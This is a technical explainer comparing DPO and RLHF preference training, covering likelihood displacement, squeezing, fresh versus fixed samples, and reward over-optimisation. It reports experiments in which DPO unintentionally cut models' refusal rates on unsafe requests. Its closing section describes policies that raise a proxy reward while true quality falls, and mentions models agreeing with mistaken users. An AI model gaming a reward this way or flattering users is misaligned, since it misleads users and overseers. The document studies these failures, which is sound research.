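The policy can express the first part, with a $\theta$ of −0.50 at a beta of 1, and the offsets supply the second. Together they match all three reward gaps, so the counts no longer affect the result. AuxDPO still falls short of the best policy in the class, which has a $\theta$ of −1.00, because a beta of 1 is too small for the approximation. At a beta of 10, AuxDPO's $\theta$ is −0.050 and the best policy's is −0.053.

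Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. They trained either on its questions, with the correct answer as the preferred response, or on general preference data from UltraFeedback. DPOP is a version of DPO that penalises a fall in the probability of the preferred response.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
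|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy on law questions from 27.25% to 23.61%, while training with AuxDPO raised it to 34.50%. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. The theory predicts an advantage in these cases because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards.

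The proof does not cover the version of AuxDPO that produced these gains, although that version may well be a better loss in practice. In the theory, useful offsets exist because there are more possible responses than parameters, but a training batch has only a handful of responses and the model has 8 billion parameters. The gradients for those responses are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. The training code therefore turns the constraint into a penalty and adds a term to keep the offsets from shrinking to zero.

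### When the reward model is too small

RLHF also has a restricted model, the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by the penalised reward each achieves under the true reward function. With unlimited data from the reference model and perfect optimisation, how they compare depends on which model class is large enough.

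| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the RLHF optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can be better |

The second row includes cases where RLHF is strictly better, even though the pairs come from the reference model. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. Training DPO on fresh samples from the current policy cannot always close this gap.

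The running example illustrates the third row if the reward model has to give B and C the same score. The best fit then scores both 1.20 above A. At beta 1, RLHF produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.311, 0.517 and 0.172, which gives a penalised reward of 0.691. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches 0.767 because it learns from the comparisons directly, without this reward model.

When both classes are too small, the two methods give identical results if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards that the policy can express implicitly. The advantage of RLHF in the example of Gopalan and colleagues therefore depends on a richer reward model, since training in two stages gives no advantage by itself. A reward model with the same single parameter as the policy, fitted to the same unequal counts, would also score the first response above the second, and RLHF would then train the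 same policy that DPO finds.

It is unclear which row describes real systems. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests a weak reward model. But judging an answer may be simpler than writing one, so a small network could represent the reward well even if a large one cannot represent the best policy. The table also gives only the direction of each difference, and a difference could be too small to matter.

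In the second half of their analysis, which concerns limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features and both methods could express it exactly. DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$ for $n$ comparisons, while a reward model that uses at most $k$ features has an error of about $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. DPO cannot exploit the sparsity because the policy's parameterisation mixes the features. In this analysis, a separate reward model can save data, but only if the reward is sparse and the fitting method searches for sparse solutions. With a more practical estimator, the bound is the square root of $k\log d/n$, or 0.03, which removes most of the advantage.

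### Pairs from a fixed dataset

In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that DPO misses the RLHF optimum whatever the policy can express, because its pairs come from a fixed dataset. They compare the DPO loss with an online loss, which is the average KL divergence from the labellers' preferences to those the policy predicts, over pairs sampled from the current policy. The RLHF optimum minimises the online loss. The DPO loss differs from the online loss by one term for the change in sampling and another for the randomness of labellers' choices. They infer from these terms that DPO and RLHF have different optima.

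That inference does not hold for an unrestricted policy, because two different losses can have the same minimiser. At the RLHF optimum in the running example, the DPO loss is 0.607 when pairs of identical responses count too. Adding the sampling term (−0.029) and the randomness term (−0.578) gives an online loss of zero, its lowest possible value. The sampling term isn't zero, but this policy still minimises the DPO loss, because a policy that predicts every pair correctly does so under any sampling scheme.

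The claim becomes true when no policy can predict every pair correctly. The way pairs are sampled then determines their weights in the projection, so training on pairs from a fixed dataset can lead to a different policy than training on pairs that the current policy generates.

### Whether the optimum must favour preferred responses

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum assigns the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The running example with beta 1 is a counterexample because the RLHF optimum assigns B a higher probability than C and still minimises the DPO loss.

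In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution in the DPO derivation is valid whichever response the optimum favours. But they say the two objectives agree only if the condition holds, because the DPO loss always falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so DPO keeps raising that relative probability past the point where RLHF stops.

The two halves of the proof treat the data differently. The first half assumes the condition and shows that the RLHF optimum is the maximum-likelihood fit to Bradley–Terry choices. This result concerns the population loss, where each pair has labels in both directions. The second half shows that, for a pair that violates the condition, moving probability from the rejected response to the preferred one lowers the loss, but it counts only one label for that pair.

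Counting both labels reverses the result. If the implicit reward gap between C and B rises from 1 to 1.5, the loss falls by 0.112 on records where the labeller chose C and rises by 0.388 on records where the labeller chose B. The average loss on this pair, weighted by how often labellers make each choice, rises by 0.023.

The second half of the proof also does not really use the condition. Moving probability from A to B lowers the loss on records that prefer B to A, and the condition holds for that pair. If the argument applied to the population loss, it would prove that DPO and RLHF differ on every pair.

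Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space", containing policies that have moved towards the preferred response but still produce the rejected one more often. They warn that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens. In the running example, the RLHF optimum is in this space. The population gradient is zero at that optimum because the contributions from the two kinds of label cancel. C is preferred in 73.1% of its comparisons with B, and each of those records has a weight of 0.269, while B is preferred in the other 26.9%, and each of those has a weight of 0.731.

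Their measurements show that the situation is common. On an UltraFeedback dataset with Llama 3 8B Instruct and a beta of 0.1, the RLHF optimum would fail to favour the preferred response in 45.5% of pairs. The difference between the two responses' log probabilities under the reference model has a standard deviation of 46.69. About 67 extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each would produce a difference that large, so length may explain much of it. The average reward correction is only 0.20, which at this beta corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02. With that gap, labellers would choose the better response just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scale is probably too small for Bradley–Terry and the 45.5% too high. If the typical gap were 1 and the log probability differences followed a normal distribution, the share would be about 37%.

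A developer may reasonably want the preferred response to be the likelier one. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO, unrelated to the earlier method with the same initials), which subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the margin. For C and B alone, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the expected loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 3.87 instead of 1. CPO therefore makes C more likely than B by fitting a stronger preference for C than labellers have.

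On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.57%, compared with 25.09% for DPO. When the researchers first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from a fifth of the data, CPO scored 27.60% and DPO 17.23%. This is good evidence that a bad reference model hurts DPO and that a margin helps, but it is not evidence that DPO differs from RLHF, because the RLHF optimum depends on the same damaged reference model and the experiment did not include RLHF.

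### One label for each pair

Yang and colleagues' argument is correct when each pair in the dataset has a single label. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling towards zero as the implicit reward gap grows, so an unrestricted policy has no finite optimum, whatever beta is. A loss of 0.01 requires an implicit reward gap of 4.6. At a beta of 0.1, the log-odds of the preferred response over the other must then rise by 46, which multiplies the odds by about $10^{20}$.

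An unrestricted reward model has the same problem because its loss has the same form. Having one label per pair therefore does not make DPO and RLHF differ if both fit the data without limit. The disputed proof compares DPO trained on a dataset with one label per pair to RLHF given the true reward, which no such dataset contains. DPO and RLHF can still differ in practice, because a developer can stop training the reward model early and then train the policy on its moderate scores.

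IPO, the method of Azar and colleagues that maximises a penalised win rate, gives each pair a finite target. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The logarithm measures how far the odds between the two responses have moved from the reference model. For a pair with one label, the loss is lowest when the logarithm equals $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 5, so the odds change by a factor of about 148, and moving them further raises the loss.

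If many labellers judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them prefer the first response, IPO's target becomes $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. For C against B considered alone, at a beta of 0.1, this is 2.31, a factor of 10. DPO's target for the same pair is 10, a factor of 22,000. A single label still exaggerates the preference under IPO, but only to a limited degree. However, IPO's optimum differs from RLHF's even with unlimited labels.

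A finite target does not solve the problems caused by a limited policy class. In the three-response example with unequal counts, Gopalan and colleagues found that IPO reached a $\theta$ of 0.10. It moved less than DPO but in the same wrong direction, and the average reward fell to 0.969.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose that labellers in the running example compare only A and B. At beta 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is 1.359 times as likely as A, and C does not enter the loss at all, however many labels there are. All of these policies are therefore optimal:

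| A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.424 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.576 |
| 0.382 | 0.518 | 0.100 | 0.718 |
| 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.900 | 1.858 |

The last policy has the highest reward only because C happens to be good. If C were a harmful answer, the DPO loss would be just as low.

RLHF also lacks data on C, so its reward model may give C any score. But once that score is fixed, the RLHF objective has a single optimum, because the drift penalty applies to every response the policy gives. If the reward model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C somewhere in between, the optimum at beta 1 gives C a probability between 0.066 and 0.161. The penalty constrains this probability less as beta falls. At beta 0.1, it can be anything from almost zero to 0.25, which is still a narrower range than the DPO loss allows.

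Researchers have proposed a coverage condition for DPO, which requires that no policy in the class give any response more than a fixed multiple of the probability the reference model gives it. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can lower the average reward even when this condition holds. In their example, the reference model gives each of three responses a third of the time, so no policy can exceed three times its probability, yet DPO still lowers the average reward. The failure comes from how often labellers compare each response with the others, which the condition doesn't address because it concerns only how often the reference model gives a response.

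Yang and colleagues require, for full equivalence between policies, that the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph, with responses as points and compared pairs as links. This fixes the relative probabilities of the responses in the graph, but not their total probability. In the table, A and B form a connected graph, but C can still take any probability. A typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt, so the loss determines only one ratio, and the network and training procedure determine the other probabilities.

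## How training moves probabilities, and why fresh samples help

The DPO loss leaves many probabilities undetermined, so the trained model depends on the steps taken during training as well as on the target. Those steps can make a preferred response less likely, and they may help explain why training on fresh samples often works better than training on a fixed dataset.

### The DPO gradient

Training lowers the loss by taking small steps against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Differentiating the DPO loss gives

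$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l)-s_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each step pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal weight. The weight is the probability, calculated from the policy's implicit rewards, that the labeller would have made the opposite choice, so it shrinks as the policy learns to predict the recorded choice.

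The loss improves whenever the gap between the two log probabilities widens, even if both fall, as in the earlier example with C and B.

Whether the preferred response's probability falls depends on how the responses share parameters. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities. A training step on one record then raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, so the preferred response always gains probability. In real networks, responses share parameters, so a change that favours one response also affects others.

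The three-response example shows the difference. Here the policy has one parameter, $\theta$, beta is 1, and the only record is one in which a labeller preferred C to B. The parameter adds $2\theta$ to A's score, $\theta$ to C's and nothing to B's, as if C had a feature that B lacks and A had twice as much of it. Gradient descent on this record always raises $\theta$.

| $\theta$ | A | B | C | DPO loss on the record | Average true reward |
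|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.474 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.313 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.127 | 0.053 |

The loss falls at every step, and so does the probability of C. Nearly all the probability goes to A, the worst response, which does not appear in the record. A policy with a separate score for each response would reach the same loss of 0.313 with the probability of C at 0.174.

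### Likelihood displacement in real models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this pattern likelihood displacement. They say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

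Researchers had previously attributed the drop to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, long responses or the preceding fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations in a simpler setting with one-token answers, where the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

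| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

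The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. The results were similar when the initial fine-tuning was skipped and when IPO replaced DPO, so neither the fine-tuning nor DPO's unbounded margin can be the whole cause.

Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. They prove that, apart from a term common to all tokens, a third token's log probability rises in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, which cancels in the difference. What remains may have little to do with "No" and can point towards "Yes". A gains most in the one-parameter example for the same reason. The proof assumes that the text vectors can be adjusted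 freely, which is not true in a real network.

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l) = \big\langle H(y_w),\,H(y_l)\big\rangle - \big\|H(y_w)\big\|^2$$

Here $H(y)$ is the sum of the network's text vectors over all positions in the response. Razin and colleagues computed the score for every pair in two public datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more severe displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised the probability of preferred responses, while training on high-scoring pairs lowered it sharply. Earlier work had suggested that displacement depends on the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this number barely predicted it.

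### Pushing down an unlikely response

Another account of displacement focuses on the rejected response. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) build on a result they credit to Ren and Sutherland, who called it the squeezing effect. When training lowers one token's probability, the most likely of the other tokens gains probability.

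Suppose A, B and C are three possible next tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A gradient step that pushes down one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| After a step of size 1 against C | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| After a step of size 1 against A | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 |

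Lowering the probability of the unlikely token C also lowers B's probability, although the step did not target B, and A gains probability from both. When the step instead lowers the probability of the likely token A, the alternatives share the probability A loses.

If both responses are a single token long, the upward and downward pushes cancel on every other token's score. In longer responses, they stop cancelling once the texts diverge, because the two pushes then act on next-token predictions that follow different text. Squeezing can therefore build up along a rejected response that the policy would rarely write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models for images and text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small but the downward push is still disproportionately large.

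*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links squeezing to models that repeat themselves, since the probability ends up on common tokens and phrases. The paper also offers squeezing as a reason why on-policy DPO often does better than DPO on a fixed dataset. The current policy probably assigns high probability to a rejected response that was just sampled from it, as in the last row of the table. For fixed datasets, the paper proposes extending the training data before DPO begins, so that the rejected responses are more probable when DPO starts to push them down.

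### Harmless and harmful displacement

Training can correctly lower the probability of a preferred response. In the running example, labellers' noisy choices make A the preferred response in about a fifth of informative pairs, but A's probability still falls from 0.600 to 0.279 at the RLHF optimum with beta 1.

If preferred responses have the same distribution as the reference model's own output, any change from that distribution during training must lower their average log probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work that equates the average drop with a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, and this step is valid under that condition. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses beforehand brings a model close to meeting it. Otherwise, the average can rise. Over the informative pairs in the running example, it is 0.30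 higher at the RLHF optimum than at the start.

When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, DPO and SimPO steadily lowered the likelihood of preferred responses. DIL, their imitation method, lowered it least and still widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses. DPO reduced accuracy on the harder MATH benchmark, as well as on school maths, from 2.34% to 1.36% on MATH, while DIL raised MATH accuracy to 2.95%. But DPO improved the model on three other benchmarks, including a rise from 58.28% to 61.26% on the science questions of ARC. A plausible reason is that a maths problem has few correct solutions, so probability taken from one is likely to move to an incorrect one, whereas other tasks have more acceptable alternatives. The comparison cannot establish this, because DIL differs from DPO in several other ways.

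The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, a judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

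In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair makes one refusal less likely in favour of a similar one, as with "Never" and "No", and probability can shift to compliant answers. The refusal rate also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on preferred responses also prevented the drop, but with a smaller gain. Training on human-labelled answers from many other models caused no displacement, so the harm in this experiment came from the model's own samples. Those samples were drawn before DPO began, so the experiment does not test training that keeps drawing new ones. It does show that a sample's source matters less than whether the two answers differ in the respect that the label is meant to teach.

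The size of the damage also depends on how training is done. Luo and colleagues ran DPO on Gemma 2B for one pass in what they describe as the same setting, and the refusal rate fell only from 80.5% to 77.0%. Their remedy, logits-SAM, slightly shifts the output layer's weights in the direction that would raise the loss, then computes the gradient at the shifted weights. This reduces movement along the directions in which the output probabilities change most sharply, and adds 2–3% to training time.

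| Method | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO, half of the pairs filtered out by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| CHES filter and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the preferred responses from 56.4% to 60.5% on dialogue and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summarisation. The size of the shift needs tuning, because at ten times the best setting the summarisation win rate dropped to 29.9%.

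Removing the downward push would prevent squeezing, but may also weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the separate effects of the two pushes in DPO. The upward push accounted for most of the effect on familiar data, whereas late in training the downward push shaped behaviour outside the training distribution. The study suggests that this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

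### The puzzle of fresh samples

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while on-policy training uses responses newly generated by the current policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* notes conflicting earlier results on whether offline methods are sufficient, and finds that methods that sample on-policy and lower the probability of some responses do better than offline ones.

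It is not obvious why fresh samples should help. In RLHF, the fresh responses are scored by a reward model rather than by people, and the reward model is trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that sampling from the policy cannot add information about what people prefer, and that passing the data through a reward model can only lose some of it.

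Like Shi and colleagues, they prove that online and offline training have the same optima if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the unrestricted optima. The one-parameter example illustrates the theorem. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C at $2\theta$, 0 and $\theta$, and a developer fits it to the record in which C is preferred to B until the loss is 0.313. It then gives A a reward of 2. RLHF at beta 1 produces A 88.6% of the time, the same as the displaced DPO policy. A would appear often in fresh samples, but the reward model would give it a high reward each time. Fresh samples can correct displacement only if the reward model generalises to A better than the policy does.

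Swamy and colleagues then tested the theorem's prediction of a tie by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both kinds of training. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per method.

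| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The two kinds of training differed only in their data, but freshness wasn't the only difference between the datasets. The best and worst of 25 summaries lie further apart than most labelled pairs, so they give a stronger signal. The training in the last row also measures drift from the offline DPO model instead of the original one, so the extra round could help by allowing more drift. With a correct reward, two such rounds at a beta of 1 lead to the same optimum as one round at 0.5, and in the running example halving beta in this way raises the win rate from 0.616 to 0.720. Swamy and colleagues partly address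 this concern by calculating a combined score for fit to the human comparisons and drift from the reference model, which the extra online round also improved.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Several explanations were already available, and Swamy and colleagues tried to isolate each one:

- Better control of drift. Offline DPO does not restrain responses outside the dataset, as the uncompared response C showed. But both kinds of training in the experiment used the same loss and drift setting, and the gap remained.
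- Easier optimisation. Redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, as extra digits do in a Sudoku. Adding new prompts, which nearly tripled the online training data, barely changed the win rate.
- A wider range of data for the reward model. The researchers built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training on top of offline DPO still helped.
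- Better generalisation by reward models. Ordinary reward models did predict held-out preferences better than a policy's log probabilities did, and they were better at picking the best of many samples. Swamy and colleagues accept this finding but ask why it should be true of networks with the same starting point and data.

In the experiment with narrower data, online DPO from the fine-tuned model only roughly matched offline DPO when the offline pairs came from that same model. Much of the first-round advantage in the table may therefore come from using the policy's own responses, regardless of who labels them. That would fit the squeezing account, under which rejected responses do less damage if they are already likely under the policy. Squeezing may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o both supplied the offline labels and judged the results, and no experiment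 varied only the likelihood of the rejected responses.

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas to produce one, a policy must encode the right direction for every cell. A network may learn the simple checking rule from few examples, even if it is large enough to represent a complicated one. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline training searches among all policies. Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward analysis gave a precise case of this idea, in which a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons.

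Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The reward model's size made almost no difference, but a larger policy wrote better summaries. This suggests that judging a summary takes a smaller network than writing one.

They also ran two tests that removed the supposed advantage of judging a summary over writing one. In the first, summaries were two words long, so writing a good one was hardly more complicated than judging it. The extra online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model never saw. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could write a top-scoring summary by copying it. Online training scored 0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.358 for a second offline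 pass.

Both predictions could easily have failed, and both came true. But the tests also changed other things. Two-word answers give displacement little room to build up, and a dataset can cover them far better than longer ones. With ROUGE-L, a reward model cannot learn the hidden references, so its feedback would be poor whichever theory is right. Easier checking is a good candidate for explaining part of the gap on summarisation, but the evidence does not show that it explains the whole gap or applies to other tasks.

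### Convergence to a target

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) approaches the same gap through statistics. Instead of starting from rewards, it assumes that an ideal language model $\pi^*$ exists and that labellers choose according to its probabilities:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y_1)^\gamma+\pi^*(y_2)^\gamma}$$

$\gamma$ sets how strongly labellers' choices reflect a difference in probability. This is a Bradley–Terry model with $\gamma\log\pi^*$ as the reward, but the target differs from the RLHF optimum because it does not depend on the reference model. In the running example with $\gamma = 1$, the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

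The paper compares two main ways of reaching the target. One fits the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, much as DPO does. The other fits a reward model first, then minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the distribution that the reward implies. This is RLHF with an added bonus for varied output. Leaving out constants, the proven limits on the forward KL from the target to the trained policy, after $n$ comparisons, are

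$$\text{likelihood: }\;\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: }\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}+\frac{C_{\mathcal R}}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal R|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and reward models. Each $C$ measures how much larger errors can be on the target's responses than on the labelled ones. Poor coverage multiplies the complexity of the policy class in the likelihood bound, but only that of the reward class in the reverse-KL bound, where the policy trains on its own responses instead of the labelled pairs.

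Suppose $\log|\Pi|$ is 1,000, $\log|\mathcal R|$ is 10, both coverage numbers are 20, $\gamma$ is 1 and there are 100,000 comparisons. The limits are 0.2 for likelihood and 0.012 for reverse KL. If the reward class is as complex as the policy class, the limit for reverse KL rises to 0.21 and reverse KL loses its advantage. The theory therefore assumes a version of the claim that checking is easier than writing, and works out what would follow.

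*Beyond RLHF* presents the result as the first theoretical explanation of why RLHF tends to beat DPO. That claim is too strong, because both expressions are upper bounds on error. A method with a looser upper bound may still have a smaller error, and proving that DPO must do worse would require a lower bound on its error.

The experiments only partly follow the theory. Two of the methods tested train the policy on a reward model's judgments without reinforcement learning. REBEL fits differences in reward with a squared error, and preference distillation fits the reward model's predicted choice probabilities. The "regularised likelihood" method fits the comparisons directly and adds a drift penalty measured on fresh samples. Win rates measure how often GPT-4 prefers a method's summary of a Reddit post to a human-written one.

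| Method | Separate reward model | Pythia 2.8B | Drift (KL), 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 64.4 | 55.6% |
| Regularised likelihood | No | 49.1% | 31.4 | 59.0% |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0% | 25.7 | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 28.4 | 83.9% |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 24.9 | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0% | 25.9 | 84.0% |

Using a reward model made a difference of more than 20 points, but the choice among methods with one made very little. Preference distillation has the same basic guarantee as the likelihood method but performed like reverse KL, so the direction of the divergence cannot explain the gap in this experiment. Controlling drift does not explain most of it either. Measuring the penalty on fresh samples halved DPO's drift on the smaller model but added less than two points to its win rate.

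### Where offline and mixed training do well

The gap does not appear in every experiment. *Beyond RLHF* also reports chat results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback responses that a reward model had scored. On Arena-Hard, regularised likelihood, which combines offline pairs with fresh samples for the penalty, won 46.5% of comparisons, compared with 45.1% for DPO, 41.9% for preference distillation and 39.8% for REBEL. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, preference distillation led with 54.5%, regularised likelihood won 53.2%, and DPO came last with 44.7%. In these tests, the ranking depended on the benchmark, and a separate reward model brought no consistent gain.

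Earlier comparisons suggest the same. For example, DPO did better than PPO in the sentiment experiment, and the better method on HH differed between Qwen and Gemma.

A developer can get some of the benefit of fresh samples without continuous reinforcement learning. In their online runs, Swamy and colleagues sampled responses once, ranked them and trained on the resulting fixed set. For Pythia 2.8B, one such round starting from the fine-tuned model did at least as well as offline DPO followed by an online round.

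## Known failures and which account explains them

Fresh samples can help a policy follow its training signal more closely, but that signal may be wrong. Researchers have repeatedly found four failures in preference-trained models, and no single account of preference training explains all four. True quality falls while the measured reward rises, models agree with mistaken users, answers become less varied, and models substitute length or formatting for quality.

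### Over-optimisation

A policy can earn ever higher scores from a reward model while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a cheap way to measure this. Tracking true quality would take a great many human labels, so a "gold" reward model stood in for the labellers. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its choices and then optimised against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. With either method, too much optimisation lowered the gold reward. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

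$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. When both are positive, the curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls.

The usual account predicts such a peak if the reward model overrates a rare, bad response. We can show this by adding a response D to the running example. The reference model gives D once in 1,000 responses and C 9.9% of the time. D's true reward is −2, but the reward model scores it at 4. The table shows the exact RLHF optimum for each beta.

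| Beta | KL from the reference model | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.502 | 0.496 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.025 | 1.134 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 2.038 | 0.266 | 2.227 | 0.631 |
| 0.1 | 6.908 | above 0.999 | 4.000 | −2.000 |

Training has fully succeeded in every row. Better optimisation would not help, because the target itself gets worse as beta falls.

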